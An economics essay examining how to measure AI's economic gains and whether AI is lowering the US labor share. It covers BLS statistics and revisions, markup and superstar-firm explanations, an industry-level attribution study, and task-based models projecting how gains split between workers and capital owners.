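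Revenue doesn't limit how large the total gain can be either. It leaves out, for example, the $172 billion a year of consumer surplus estimated from surveys of US users. Businesses can also gain far more than they pay. According to Nishball and colleagues, agents now use a few dollars' worth of tokens to do some tasks that used to cost thousands of dollars in staff time. If suppliers as a whole collected $68 billion a year, the total gain would be $136 billion if that was half of it, or $3.4 trillion if it was 2 percent. Lorica notes that the revenue open to AI developers is different from the more than $40 trillion of value that, according to Anthropic, knowledge workers produce each year.

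Price changes would reveal more than revenue does. When a supplier cuts its price, the buyers' gain is roughly

gain = (old price − new price) × (old quantity + new quantity) / 2

If the price of a unit falls from $1.00 to $0.90 and usage rises from 100 to 130 units, buyers gain $11.50 while the supplier's revenue rises from $100 to $117. Repeating this over many price changes would show how much buyers value AI at each price. The estimate works only if demand doesn't shift for other reasons, but new models, which can shift it, often arrive with new prices. It also requires data on quantities sold. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic's filing gives neither the number of tokens its models process for customers nor the revenue per token, although US rules require oil and gas producers to publish equivalent figures.

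## Reading the labor share for signs of AI

Unlike company accounts, which cover one firm or supplier at a time, the labor share covers most of an economy. It is the percentage of output that goes to wages, benefits and the estimated labor income of the self-employed, so it should fall if AI moves income from workers to owners on a large scale. The US labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But the share was falling long before ChatGPT, and its recent path depends on how statisticians treat tariffs, worn-out equipment and the income of the self-employed.

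### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics computes it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides labor compensation by output, both in current dollars, for the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76 percent of GDP. The sector excludes government and nonprofit organisations because statisticians estimate their output largely from what they pay their staff, which would push the labor share towards 100 percent. Giandrea and Sprague (2017), in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, describe the method, which comes down to

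labor share = W × (Hₑ + Hₛ) / Y

where W is employees' average hourly compensation including benefits, Hₑ is the hours employees work, Hₛ is the hours the self-employed work, and Y is the sector's value added.

BLS has good records of employees' pay, but a self-employed plumber's income mixes pay for work with a return on the van and tools. BLS therefore assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay for their work as employees do. Suppose employees work 90 hours at $50 an hour, the self-employed work 10 hours, and output is $9,400. BLS counts $5,000 of labor income, a labor share of 53 percent. If the self-employed took in $1,000, the method implicitly treats $500 of it as capital income.

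The labor share doesn't show how pay is divided among workers. An extra $10 million in pay for a few AI researchers raises it as much as an extra $10 million spread over thousands of clerks.

### The series and its revisions

The labor share hovered around 63 percent through the late 20th century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The table adds figures from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Scheid (2026), *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*.

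| Period | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1960, the highest | 66.2% |
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| 1990s, average | 61.7% |
| Since the start of 2020, average to spring 2026 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026, as published by August | 53.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026, as published in December | 52.7% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable, because BLS revises the figures as better data on pay and output arrive. BLS first estimated the first-quarter labor share at 54.1 percent (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). It lowered that figure to 53.7 percent after cutting its estimate of annualized growth in hourly compensation from 3.1 percent, as reported in May (investingLive, 2026), to 2.1 percent. By November, BLS had raised its estimate of compensation growth for the same quarter to 5.1 percent.

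The November release makes it possible to work out what the first-quarter share became. The labor share moves in line with unit labor costs (labor compensation per unit of output) divided by the price of output. In the third quarter those indexes stood at 124.4 and 132.7, and BLS put the labor share at 53.0 percent. In the first quarter they stood at 124.0 and 129.8, so the first-quarter share was

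53.0 × (124.0 / 129.8) / (124.4 / 132.7) = 54.0 percent

The published 53.7 percent is therefore out of date, and the fall to 52.7 percent was about 1.3 points instead of 1.0. The second-quarter figure changed even more. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported it as 52.8 percent in September, but the November indexes imply about 53.4.

Revisions of this size matter because AI's effect so far would be small even if workers received none of the gain. If AI raises output by g percent, the change in the labor share is roughly

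change in labor share = g × (m − s)

where m is the marginal labor share, the percentage of the additional output that is paid to labor, and s is the existing labor share. With g at 1 percent, s at 54 percent and m at zero, the labor share falls by about half a point. An analyst looking for a change that small needs to wait until the revisions settle, and to take every quarter from the same release.

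### What the headline figure leaves to capital

Some of what BLS does not count as labor income goes to no owner, though news reports often describe all of it as capital income.

The treatment of the self-employed affects the labor share's trend as well as its level. Giandrea and Sprague report that Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the decline they studied to the equal-pay assumption. In 17 quarters from 1981 to 1987, the assumption gave the self-employed more labor income than their total income, which would mean that their capital was losing money. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an article for the Tax Foundation think tank, DiSalvo and York estimate that the portion of self-employment income BLS implicitly assigns to capital rose from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today.

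Tax rules have caused a similar distortion among incorporated businesses. Since a 1986 reform, many owners have moved to business forms known as pass-throughs, whose profits appear on the owners' personal tax returns. A dentist who used to draw a $400,000 salary from her practice might now draw $150,000 and take the rest as profit. She does the same work for the same income, but $250,000 has moved from labor to capital in the statistics. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) found that adjusting for the move to pass-throughs removes a third of the decline in the corporate sector's labor share between 1978 and 2017. Elsby and co-authors studied a different decline, so the two corrections cannot simply be added.

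Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete assets, is also part of gross output. This matters for AI because chips lose their value quickly. Suppose output is $100, of which labor gets $60, depreciation takes $15 and owners keep $25. AI investment then raises output to $105 and depreciation to $20, while labor and owners get the same as before. The labor share of gross output falls from 60 to 57 percent, although owners gained nothing. Labor's share of net output, which excludes depreciation, stays at 71 percent.

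Taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes and customs duties, also count in the labor share's denominator, although neither workers nor owners receive them. If higher tariffs add $1 to every $100 of measured output, the BLS labor share falls by about half a point. In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes these taxes. His adjusted labor share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall further between ChatGPT's release and the first quarter of 2026. Prakken expects AI agents to lower it eventually. The adjusted series stops just before the two lowest quarters in the BLS data, so it can't show whether taxes also explain the latest fall.

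The accounts record most pay when staff earn it, but data limitations mean they record stock options only when staff exercise them. An AI company that pays its engineers partly in options can therefore appear to have low labor costs while it grows and high ones once the engineers exercise their options.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| BLS, nonfarm business | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) | About 63% in the late 20th century |
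| Haver Analytics, without production taxes | No fall from late 2022 to early 2026 | 69% in 2000, 61% in 2022 |
| DiSalvo and York, employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | 50.4% (second quarter of 2026) | – |
| DiSalvo and York, employees' pay as a share of net income | 68.3% (second quarter of 2026) | About 69% in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s |

DiSalvo and York conclude that the labor share is within its historical range, which is true of their net measure, but that range is wide. In the same data, owners' share of net income (profits, interest and rent) rose from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent in 2026, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021. Their measure also subtracts corporate income tax but not workers' income tax, so a cut in the corporate tax rate raises capital's share even if production and pay stay the same.

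### Automation, markups and large firms

The formula that economists use to estimate markups also explains why the labor share is ambiguous. Applied to labor and rearranged, it becomes

labor share = θ / μ

where θ is labor's output elasticity (how strongly output responds to extra labor) and μ is the markup. With θ at 0.65 and μ at 1.20, the labor share is 54.2 percent. If AI takes over some of the tasks people did and θ falls to 0.63, the labor share falls to 52.5 percent. If θ stays put but firms gain pricing power and μ rises to 1.24, it falls to 52.4 percent.

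Two such economies would look almost the same in the BLS data, but different groups would capture the gains. If automation happens in a competitive market, customers get lower prices and the owners of the machines get an ordinary return. If markups rise instead, the firm's owners gain at their customers' expense, perhaps with no productivity gain at all. The formula also assumes that employers pay the going wage, and an employer with the power to hold wages down also lowers the labor share.

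Automation does not always lower the labor share. Prakken's prediction depends on how easily AI replaces workers as it gets cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is σ, the ratio of payments to AI to payments to labor is proportional to (wage / price of AI)^(σ − 1). If the price of AI halves relative to wages, this ratio rises by 41 percent when σ is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when σ is 0.5. It falls in the second case because firms buy only a little more AI and pay much less for each unit. Giandrea and Sprague cite the economist Robert Lawrence, who argues that capital and labor were already complements (σ below 1) before generative AI. He attributes the falling labor share to technical change that increased the effective labor each worker supplies.

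The revenue shares of other inputs can help distinguish automation from higher markups. A higher markup reduces the share of revenue that goes to every variable input, including materials, whereas automation reduces labor's share and leaves more for the others. Highfill and Samuels found that costs in the most AI-intensive US industries shifted from labor towards capital and materials in 2022 and 2023, which looks more like automation. But the effect is faint. Labor's average share of gross output (sales before subtracting purchased inputs) fell from 35.8 to 34.5 percent in the AI-intensive industries and from 31.0 to 29.9 percent in the rest, a fall of about 3.5 percent of the starting level in both groups. The relationship with AI was statistically significant for yearly changes in the shares but not for their levels.

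The labor share can also fall without any firm paying staff a smaller part of its value added. In 2020 David Autor and co-authors argued that much of the US decline came from sales moving to "superstar" firms, which are very productive and pay staff a small part of their value added. Suppose a small firm pays staff 70 percent of its value added and a large one pays 40 percent. If each produces half of the total, the labor share is 55 percent. If the large firm's portion grows to 60 percent, the labor share falls to 52 percent.

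The superstar-firm explanation fits the New York Fed economists' finding that the labor share's declines after the last three recessions happened entirely within industries, since business can shift from small firms to large ones in the same industry. After correcting for pass-throughs, Smith and colleagues found that superstar firms mattered more. AI could speed up the shift toward large firms, because AI investment before 2019 mainly helped companies that were already large.

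AI might also move income between industries. Employees received 74 percent of value added in professional and business services in 2014, but only 37 percent in the information industry, which includes software. If a consultancy replaces $100 of its own work with $100 of software, and both industries pay employees their average percentages, labor income falls by $37. Such shifts between industries contributed little or nothing to the decline in the labor share up to 2024, when firms were only starting to spend heavily on AI.

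### Most of the decline came before generative AI

The BLS indexes published in November imply a labor share of about 54.7 percent in the first quarter of 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT's release. The share was 63 percent in the late 20th century and is 52.7 percent today, so about eight of the ten points of decline came before most firms could have done much with generative AI.

The recent rise in productivity growth also started too early for AI to be its main cause. Productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, but AI investment was still small when the acceleration began, as EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* points out. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the gains came from a decade of older automation, cost cutting and capital spending. James Knightley of the bank ING sees a larger role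 for AI, and told Scheid that it has already let many firms delay or reduce hiring.

The latest fall in the labor share is a better test of AI's effect, because AI agents were in wide use by 2026. Growth in the labor share roughly equals growth in hourly compensation minus growth in productivity and output prices. The table applies this formula to the November and December releases.

| Growth over four quarters | To third quarter of 2025 | To third quarter of 2026 |
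|---|---|---|
| Hourly compensation | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Output per hour | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Output prices | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Labor share, in percent of its level | −1.2% | −2.3% |

The share fell almost twice as fast in the second year, by about 1.2 points. Pay grew at the same rate in both years and productivity grew slightly more slowly in the second, so higher prices account for the difference. Output prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, during a period of oil-driven inflation. Expensive oil probably also lowers the labor share directly, since mining, which includes oil extraction, paid only 22 percent of its value added to employees in 2014. An AI productivity boom would instead bring faster growth in output per hour, with no particular reason for prices to rise faster.

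Data for nonfinancial corporations give the AI explanation more support. Their productivity rose by 5.0 percent over the year and their profits per unit of output by 18.7 percent, which is consistent with firms producing more with the same staff and keeping the gain. But these figures are subject to revision too. In November, BLS cut its estimate of the sector's 2025 productivity growth from 2.9 to 2.1 percent.

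AI may also already be lowering the labor share through the profits of its suppliers. Nvidia's quarterly net income of $65.3 billion comes to about $260 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of nonfarm business output. If all of it counted as US output, Nvidia's profit alone would lower the labor share by about half a point. The true figure is probably smaller, because some of that income may be gains on investments, and the accounts may treat part of the profit on chips made in Taiwan as foreign output. Such an effect would come from the boom in building data centers, so it would be little evidence of whether firms that use AI are sharing their gains with staff.

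### The main attempt at attribution

Researchers can't separate the effects of AI from those of oil, tariffs and superstar firms in national totals, so they compare parts of the economy that AI affects to different degrees. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of AI's effect on the labor share, using administrative records that cover more than 95 percent of US employers from 2017 to 2024.

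The study compares industries within states. It calculates each one's exposure to AI from the occupations it employed before the pandemic. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the oil industry in Oklahoma. The study then uses difference-in-differences to compare how output, employment and pay changed in more and less exposed state industries. This method removes the effects of anything that affected a whole state in a given year, such as a state tax cut, or an industry nationwide, such as a rise in the world oil price.

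In a ProMarket article about the paper, Makridis and Johnston report that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by about 10 percent by 2024, employment by 3.9 percent and the total wage bill by 4.8 percent. Employment rose by about 4 percent where AI requires human collaboration. Where AI can do tasks on its own, they found no significant effect on employment, and total wages fell slightly. The employment gains were concentrated in states where workers changed jobs often.

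They conclude that workers receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output, which is an estimate of the marginal labor share. If labor starts with 60 percent of output, the calculation is

0.60 × 4.8% / 10% = 29%

The arithmetic is correct, but the article's claim that one standard deviation of exposure lowers the labor share by five percentage points is not. The share would fall from 60 percent to 57.2 percent (0.60 × 1.048 / 1.10), a drop of 2.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. Using the five-point figure in a forecast would nearly double the effect.

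The 29 cents also depends on the output estimate. The working paper's abstract puts the output effect at 7 percent, not 10. With the same wage-bill figure, a 7 percent effect would raise workers' portion to 41 cents and shrink the fall in the labor share to 1.2 points. The two output figures may come from different versions of the study or cover different years, in which case the wage-bill figure could differ too.

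Employment rose by 3.9 percent and the wage bill by 4.8 percent, so pay per worker rose by only about 0.9 percent. By the same calculation, about 23 of the 29 cents went to pay for additional workers and about 5 to higher pay per worker. Many of the additional workers would otherwise have been working elsewhere, so they gain only the increase over their previous pay. Output per worker rose by about 5.9 percent, so wage pass-through was about 15 percent, at the top of the 5 to 15 percent range in the older studies of firms.

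The other 71 cents, which Makridis and Johnston describe as profit, also includes depreciation, rent, interest and production taxes, as the non-labor share does in the national figures. The design compares cases within the same industry and year, so it cancels out any price cut that the industry makes nationwide. The 29 and 71 cents therefore split the extra value added between labor and everything else, and neither includes customers' gains from such price cuts.

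### Did AI cause the difference?

The effects on output and employment began in 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston say that AI had already reached workplaces through enterprise tools such as GitHub Copilot, the writing tool Jasper and Microsoft's business applications built on GPT-3. They cite a 139 percent rise in venture capital investment in AI start-ups in 2021 as evidence of early demand. Wages began to rise in 2022, a year after output and employment, as they would expect if firms hire first and adjust pay later.

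These tools existed, but they were probably too little used to have affected the output of whole industries. Microsoft's Copilot trial started only in September 2022, and few of the programmers offered the tool signed up at first. Venture capital boomed in 2021 across most kinds of technology company, and the money a start-up raises doesn't measure what its customers produce. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Output per worker rose by 5.9 percent for one standard deviation of exposure, about 20 times the 0.29 percent average effect on sales per employee that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues.

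The pandemic is a more likely cause of much of the 2021 effect. The occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, writing and analysis, are also ones people can do from home. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists suitability for remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic among the ways exposed occupations differ from others. Demand for software and online services also surged. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply before ChatGPT was released. Something other than generative AI was therefore raising and lowering demand for these workers in the years when Johnston and Makridis's effects appeared.

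The design removes nationwide changes in each industry, so a national boom in software cannot explain the result by itself. But remote work changed where companies put their staff. If an energy company moved its programmers and analysts from California to Texas in 2021, the Texas oil industry, with its office jobs, would have grown faster than Oklahoma's, and the estimate would have included the difference as an effect of AI exposure. The state and industry controls would not remove this difference, because it affects one industry in one state.

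A direct check would be to score each industry in each state by how much of its 2019 work people could have done from home, and to include that score alongside AI exposure, with a separate effect for each year. If the exposure effect from 2021 shrank and a new one appeared after 2022, the later effect would be a better estimate of what AI did. A second check would be to replace AI exposure with actual AI use.

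In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels tried the second check with surveys from 2025 and 2026 that asked workers how often they used AI. Industries within states where more workers used AI frequently had stronger output growth after 2020 and somewhat higher employment, though the employment estimates were imprecise. An employer survey that measured AI use only by industry did not show the same output pattern. The researchers call their estimates "descriptive rather than causal". Since the surveys measure AI use four or five years after the growth began, fast-growing businesses may simply have been quicker to adopt AI.

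## Projecting the split with task-based models

The effect of AI on the labor share is still too small to separate cleanly from the effects of oil prices, tariffs and the pandemic, so forecasts of the split rely heavily on theory. Most use a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard version in 2018. In this version, wages can rise or fall, depending on how much cheaper AI is than the people it replaces and how quickly investors respond.

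### Which tasks go to machines

As Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the rule, a firm uses a machine for a task when

ψK / r ≥ ψL / w

where ψK and ψL are the amounts of the task that a machine and a worker complete in an hour, r is the hourly cost of the machine and w is the wage. Suppose a clerk on $30 an hour checks 10 invoices, which costs $3 each. A machine that costs $4 an hour and checks two invoices does the job for $2 each, so the firm uses the machine. If the wage fell below $20, the clerk would get the work back.

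In the simplest version of the model, each task takes a fixed percentage of total spending. If people do the tasks that account for 60 percent of spending, the labor share is 60 percent. By definition,

wage = labor share × output / hours worked

so if hours do not change, wage growth equals output growth plus growth in the labor share. Suppose AI takes over tasks worth 3 percent of output, and the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent. Output must then rise by 5.3 percent (60/57) for wages not to fall.

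### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Automation affects wages in opposite directions. Workers who used to do the automated tasks compete for the remaining ones, which lowers pay (the displacement effect). Cheaper production also raises output, which increases demand for workers in the tasks that machines don't do (the productivity effect). In the model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), automation always lowers the labor share, but wages can rise or fall.

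Suppose AI takes over tasks worth 3 percent of output and does them for 27 percent less than workers did. If the stock of other machines and buildings stays the same, output rises by a little under 1 percent and wages fall by about 4 percent. Wages would fall unless AI were more than 80 percent cheaper than the workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that displaces many people for a small saving "so-so" automation.

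But automation raises the return on capital, so investors buy more machines until the return is back where it started. By then capital is 15 percent higher, output 7 percent higher and wages 1.7 percent higher than before the automation, even though the labor share is still 57 percent. The same technology can therefore cut pay for some years and raise it afterwards. If AI keeps taking over tasks faster than investors can add capital, pay can stay lower for a long time.

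The third effect is that people may start to do new kinds of work, such as auditing the decisions of AI agents. If new tasks worth 3 percent of output went to people, the labor share in the example would return to 60 percent and wages would grow as fast as output. Forecasters have little evidence on how quickly AI will create such work, and many leave it out. Jones and Tonetti treat all tasks as things people have always done, such as tilling soil, and allow only new ways of doing them, such as using a plow or a tractor. One reason is that every task is essential in their model, so an extra task could reduce output.

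Jones and Tonetti's model also implies that automation can displace workers before it saves money. When a machine improves gradually, a firm switches to it once it costs the same as the worker, so the savings come only later, as the machine gets better. They estimate that at any given task, US machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Had private businesses stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to date the automation of each task. AI may break this pattern where a new model can suddenly do a task for a small fraction of a worker's cost, because the firm then saves money as soon as it replaces the worker.

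### Hulten's rule and Acemoglu's small estimate

To get from single tasks to a whole economy, economists use a result by Charles Hulten. For small savings in a competitive economy,

gain in total productivity = affected tasks' share of output × cost saving on those tasks

The best-known application to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula with different inputs.

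| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI will pay within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Multiplying Acemoglu's first two inputs gives the share of output that AI affects, 4.6 percent. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs, US firms would profit from using AI in only that fraction of suitable tasks. The 27 percent is the average of two early experiments, on writing and on customer support.

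Acemoglu also predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labor income, but a gain this small can't move the shares far. If total pay stayed the same and owners kept the whole 0.7 percent, the labor share would fall from 60 to about 59.6 percent, a smaller change than some of the revisions US statisticians make to the published figure. With Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent gain, it could fall to 56.2 percent without total pay falling. Under the larger estimate, the labor share could therefore fall noticeably even if workers' pay rose.

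About half of the tenfold difference between the two estimates comes from exposure, and a third from how often AI is worth using. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent exposure figure is the less secure of these inputs. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and they assume that the exposed share of output is similar. Their full range, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, summarizes what the formula could establish in 2024 better than either central figure.

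### What newer evidence changes

The share of tasks where AI is worth using has changed most. Aghion and Bunel reached 50 percent by assuming that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year. If the cost halved every year, the share would be about 80 percent, according to the study of computer vision. Prices have since moved towards the faster case, judging by SemiAnalysis's estimate that the cost per token fell tenfold between the H100 and a newer Nvidia chip.

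Acemoglu's exposure figure of 19.9 percent covers tasks that GPT-4 could help with in principle, and he expected less than a quarter of them to be affected within a decade. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that the tasks people already use its Claude models for make up 18 to 20 percent of the wage bill. This is an upper limit on current use, because a task can count as covered when only some of the people who do it use Claude. But it suggests that Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6 percent for affected tasks was too low.

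Anthropic estimated the gain at 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks. It did not test whether using AI is worthwhile, on the grounds that people who use Claude have already decided that it is. *AI Economics* questions this reasoning with the example of a paralegal who earns $40 an hour and has a 20-minute drafting task. If AI saves her five minutes, the saving is worth $3.33, and setting up the tool and checking for errors could use up all of it.

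Savings per task have also grown, but less of them reaches finished work than early experiments suggested. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2 percent of labor costs after ten years. In Suh and Oh's survey, AI had already cut working time across the Korean workforce by 1.4 percent in mid-2025, though little of that time became extra output. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, about twice the gain Acemoglu projects over ten. Acemoglu's estimate already looks too low on both comparisons.

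Other forecasts mostly fall near Aghion and Bunel's. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation* describes an estimate by the economist Jonathan Haskel, based on investment in software and other intangible assets, that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's figures are for total factor productivity, so they need converting to be comparable with Haskel's. If capital grows until its return is back to normal, dividing them by the labor share gives labor productivity growth. With a labor share of 60 percent, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points become about 1.1 and Acemoglu's 0.07 become 0.12.

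All of these estimates except perhaps Haskel's leave out AI that speeds up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu omits the most important ways AI could raise growth, and Aghion and Bunel make a similar point about their own figure. Automating the production of goods and services raises growth only until every firm has adopted AI, while automating the production of ideas could raise it permanently. AI developers already use their models heavily in their own research, so this omission matters more now than in 2024.

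### Large savings and weak links

Hulten's rule is accurate only for small savings. When savings are large, the gain depends on how easily customers and firms can replace one task with another (the elasticity of substitution between tasks). Suppose AI cuts by 90 percent the cost of tasks that make up 10 percent of spending, and all other input costs stay the same. Hulten's rule gives a gain of 9 percent.

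| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output | Rise in output if the tasks became free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 23% |
| 1 | 26% | Unlimited |
| 2 | 90% | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1 and call the tasks "weak links", because the scarcest task limits total output however cheap the others become. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cheaper tasks' share of spending falls from 10 to 3.4 percent, and spending shifts to the other tasks, including those that people do. Improving machines at tasks already automated therefore raises the labor share, while automating more tasks lowers it. Jones and Tonetti credit earlier work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu with showing that these effects can offset each other for a long time, which may be why labor kept a large share of income through two centuries of automation.

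In the simulations, growth rises for at least 50 years because automation produces more ideas, which produce further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, income becomes infinite around 2060, which only means that the model is no longer usable at that point. Even in this case, growth does not explode until machines take over the last human tasks, and until then the jobs people hold limit output.

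### How easily AI replaces labor

A related elasticity, between AI and the workers who could do the same tasks, also affects wages. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses a common form of production function:

Y = K^α × N^(1 − α)

Here K is physical capital such as buildings and ordinary machines, α is its share of output, and N combines labor with AI. The elasticity of substitution between labor and AI inside N is σ. If the amount of labor is fixed, the wage is proportional to

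K^α × N^(1/σ − α)

so with K fixed, more AI raises wages only if σ is below 1/α. Wabenga Yango sets α at 0.33, which puts the threshold at about 3. The table shows what happens when AI raises N by 10 percent, starting from a labor share of 60 percent.

| Elasticity σ | Wage change if K is fixed | Wage change if K also grows 10% | New labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +17% | +21% | 66% |
| 2 | +1.6% | +4.9% | 57% |
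| 5 | −1.2% | +1.9% | 56% |
| Perfect substitutes | −3.1% | 0 | 55% |

With K fixed, output rises by 6.6 percent in every row, but the wage effect ranges from a large gain to a loss. In the third column, where physical capital has caught up, the threshold disappears. α is therefore best read as the share of output that goes to inputs whose supply can't expand during the forecast period. Over two years, these inputs include most buildings and power stations. Over twenty, they may be mainly land and minerals, which would make α much smaller and the threshold much higher.

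Wabenga Yango argues that σ is safely below 3, since published estimates are mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 and reach only about 1.3. But these estimates concern capital and labor in general, and he acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. AI that works through a whole project is probably a closer substitute for some employees than a lathe or a spreadsheet, which can replace people in only a few tasks. Jackson and Kanik assume that AI is a perfect substitute for some employees. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 between AI's code and the human work that follows it suggests weaker substitution, but it measures how well one stage of the work can replace another, so it would not apply if AI took over the reviewing too.

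Confusing the two elasticities can reverse a forecast. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that long-run wages stagnate when tasks are strong complements and grow when they are close substitutes, which seems to contradict the table above. But the paper varies the elasticity between tasks and also lets firms choose how many tasks to automate. When tasks are complements, automation keeps spreading, and in the long run the displacement effect exactly cancels the productivity effect. When tasks are close substitutes, some tasks are left unautomated, so people keep doing them and gain from better machines elsewhere.

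### Could a lower labor share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a lower labor share would raise wages in 12 industrialized countries, because output would grow by enough to outweigh workers' smaller share of it. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per hour of work. At a labor share of 60 percent, wages rise as the share falls if each one-point fall raises output by more than about 1.7 percent. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) raises wages by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019.

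The proof is sound on its assumptions, but the estimate has a serious flaw. The US figures are close to a special case in which

output per hour = A × k^(1 − λ)

where k is capital per hour of work, λ is the labor share and A is total factor productivity. Autor and Kausik calculate what happens when λ falls while A stays the same. With k at $180, lowering λ from 0.60 to 0.57 raises output by 17 percent and wages by 11 percent. But if an analyst records the same capital as 0.18 thousand dollars, output falls by 5 percent and wages fall by 10 percent. The choice between dollars and thousands of dollars can't decide whether automation helps workers. A change in technology that alters λ generally alters A too, and the calculation needs evidence on how much. The 2.4 percent is therefore not a usable forecast.

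The assumption of competition also matters. A rise in the average markup from 1.20 to 1.24, as in the labor-share example, would cut wages by about 3 percent without raising output. Autor and Kausik accept that a fall in the labor share caused by market power would lower wages, so their result can't be applied to the US decline without knowing how much of that decline came from markups, which economists still dispute.

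Constant returns describe AI developers poorly, because training a model costs the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a billion. Developers must charge more than marginal cost to recover that expense, so competition between them can't be perfect either. Constant returns are a more reasonable approximation for the thousands of law firms and shops that rent the models.

### Which tasks within a job

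A model with one wage for everyone misses large differences between workers. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on an occupation depends on whether automation removes its expert tasks or its simple ones. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If AI takes over the judgement and leaves the bookkeeper to collect receipts, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Four decades of US data on occupations fit both predictions.

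An AI exposure score would treat both bookkeepers alike because it only counts tasks. The theory, applied to the customer-support trial by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, suggests that an assistant that helps novices far more than experts could reduce what employers will pay for experience, even while everyone's productivity rises.

The three kinds of worker in Jackson and Kanik's model give a more extreme result. As long as AI competes with replaceable workers for jobs, the wage of AI's builders relative to theirs is

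builders' wage / replaceable workers' wage = (A × Φ)^(1/c)

where A is AI productivity, c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and Φ is a constant. If c is one half, doubling AI productivity quadruples the wage gap. The number of workers of each kind does not appear in the formula, so retraining some coders as machine-learning engineers would benefit those who moved but would not narrow the gap between the two groups. This follows from perfect substitution, and a weaker form of competition between AI and workers would make the numbers matter again.

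### When AI does nearly all tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study the case in which AI eventually does every task that people can do. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If enough tasks always remain too complex for AI, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of what people can do has a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment.

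At that point the price of compute sets the wage. If AI can do an hour of someone's work with $2 of computing, no employer will pay much more than $2 an hour for it. How well off the worker is also depends on prices, and goods made with cheap compute get cheaper too. In the table for Wabenga Yango's model, wages are unchanged when AI is a perfect substitute and everything else can grow in step with it.

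Workers do worse when production depends on inputs that can't grow, such as land, minerals or sites for power stations. Suppose the owners of these inputs receive 33 percent of output, and AI adds nine times as much work as all people do.

| Income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 67 | 31 |
| AI owners | 0 | 282 |
| Owners of scarce inputs | 33 | 154 |
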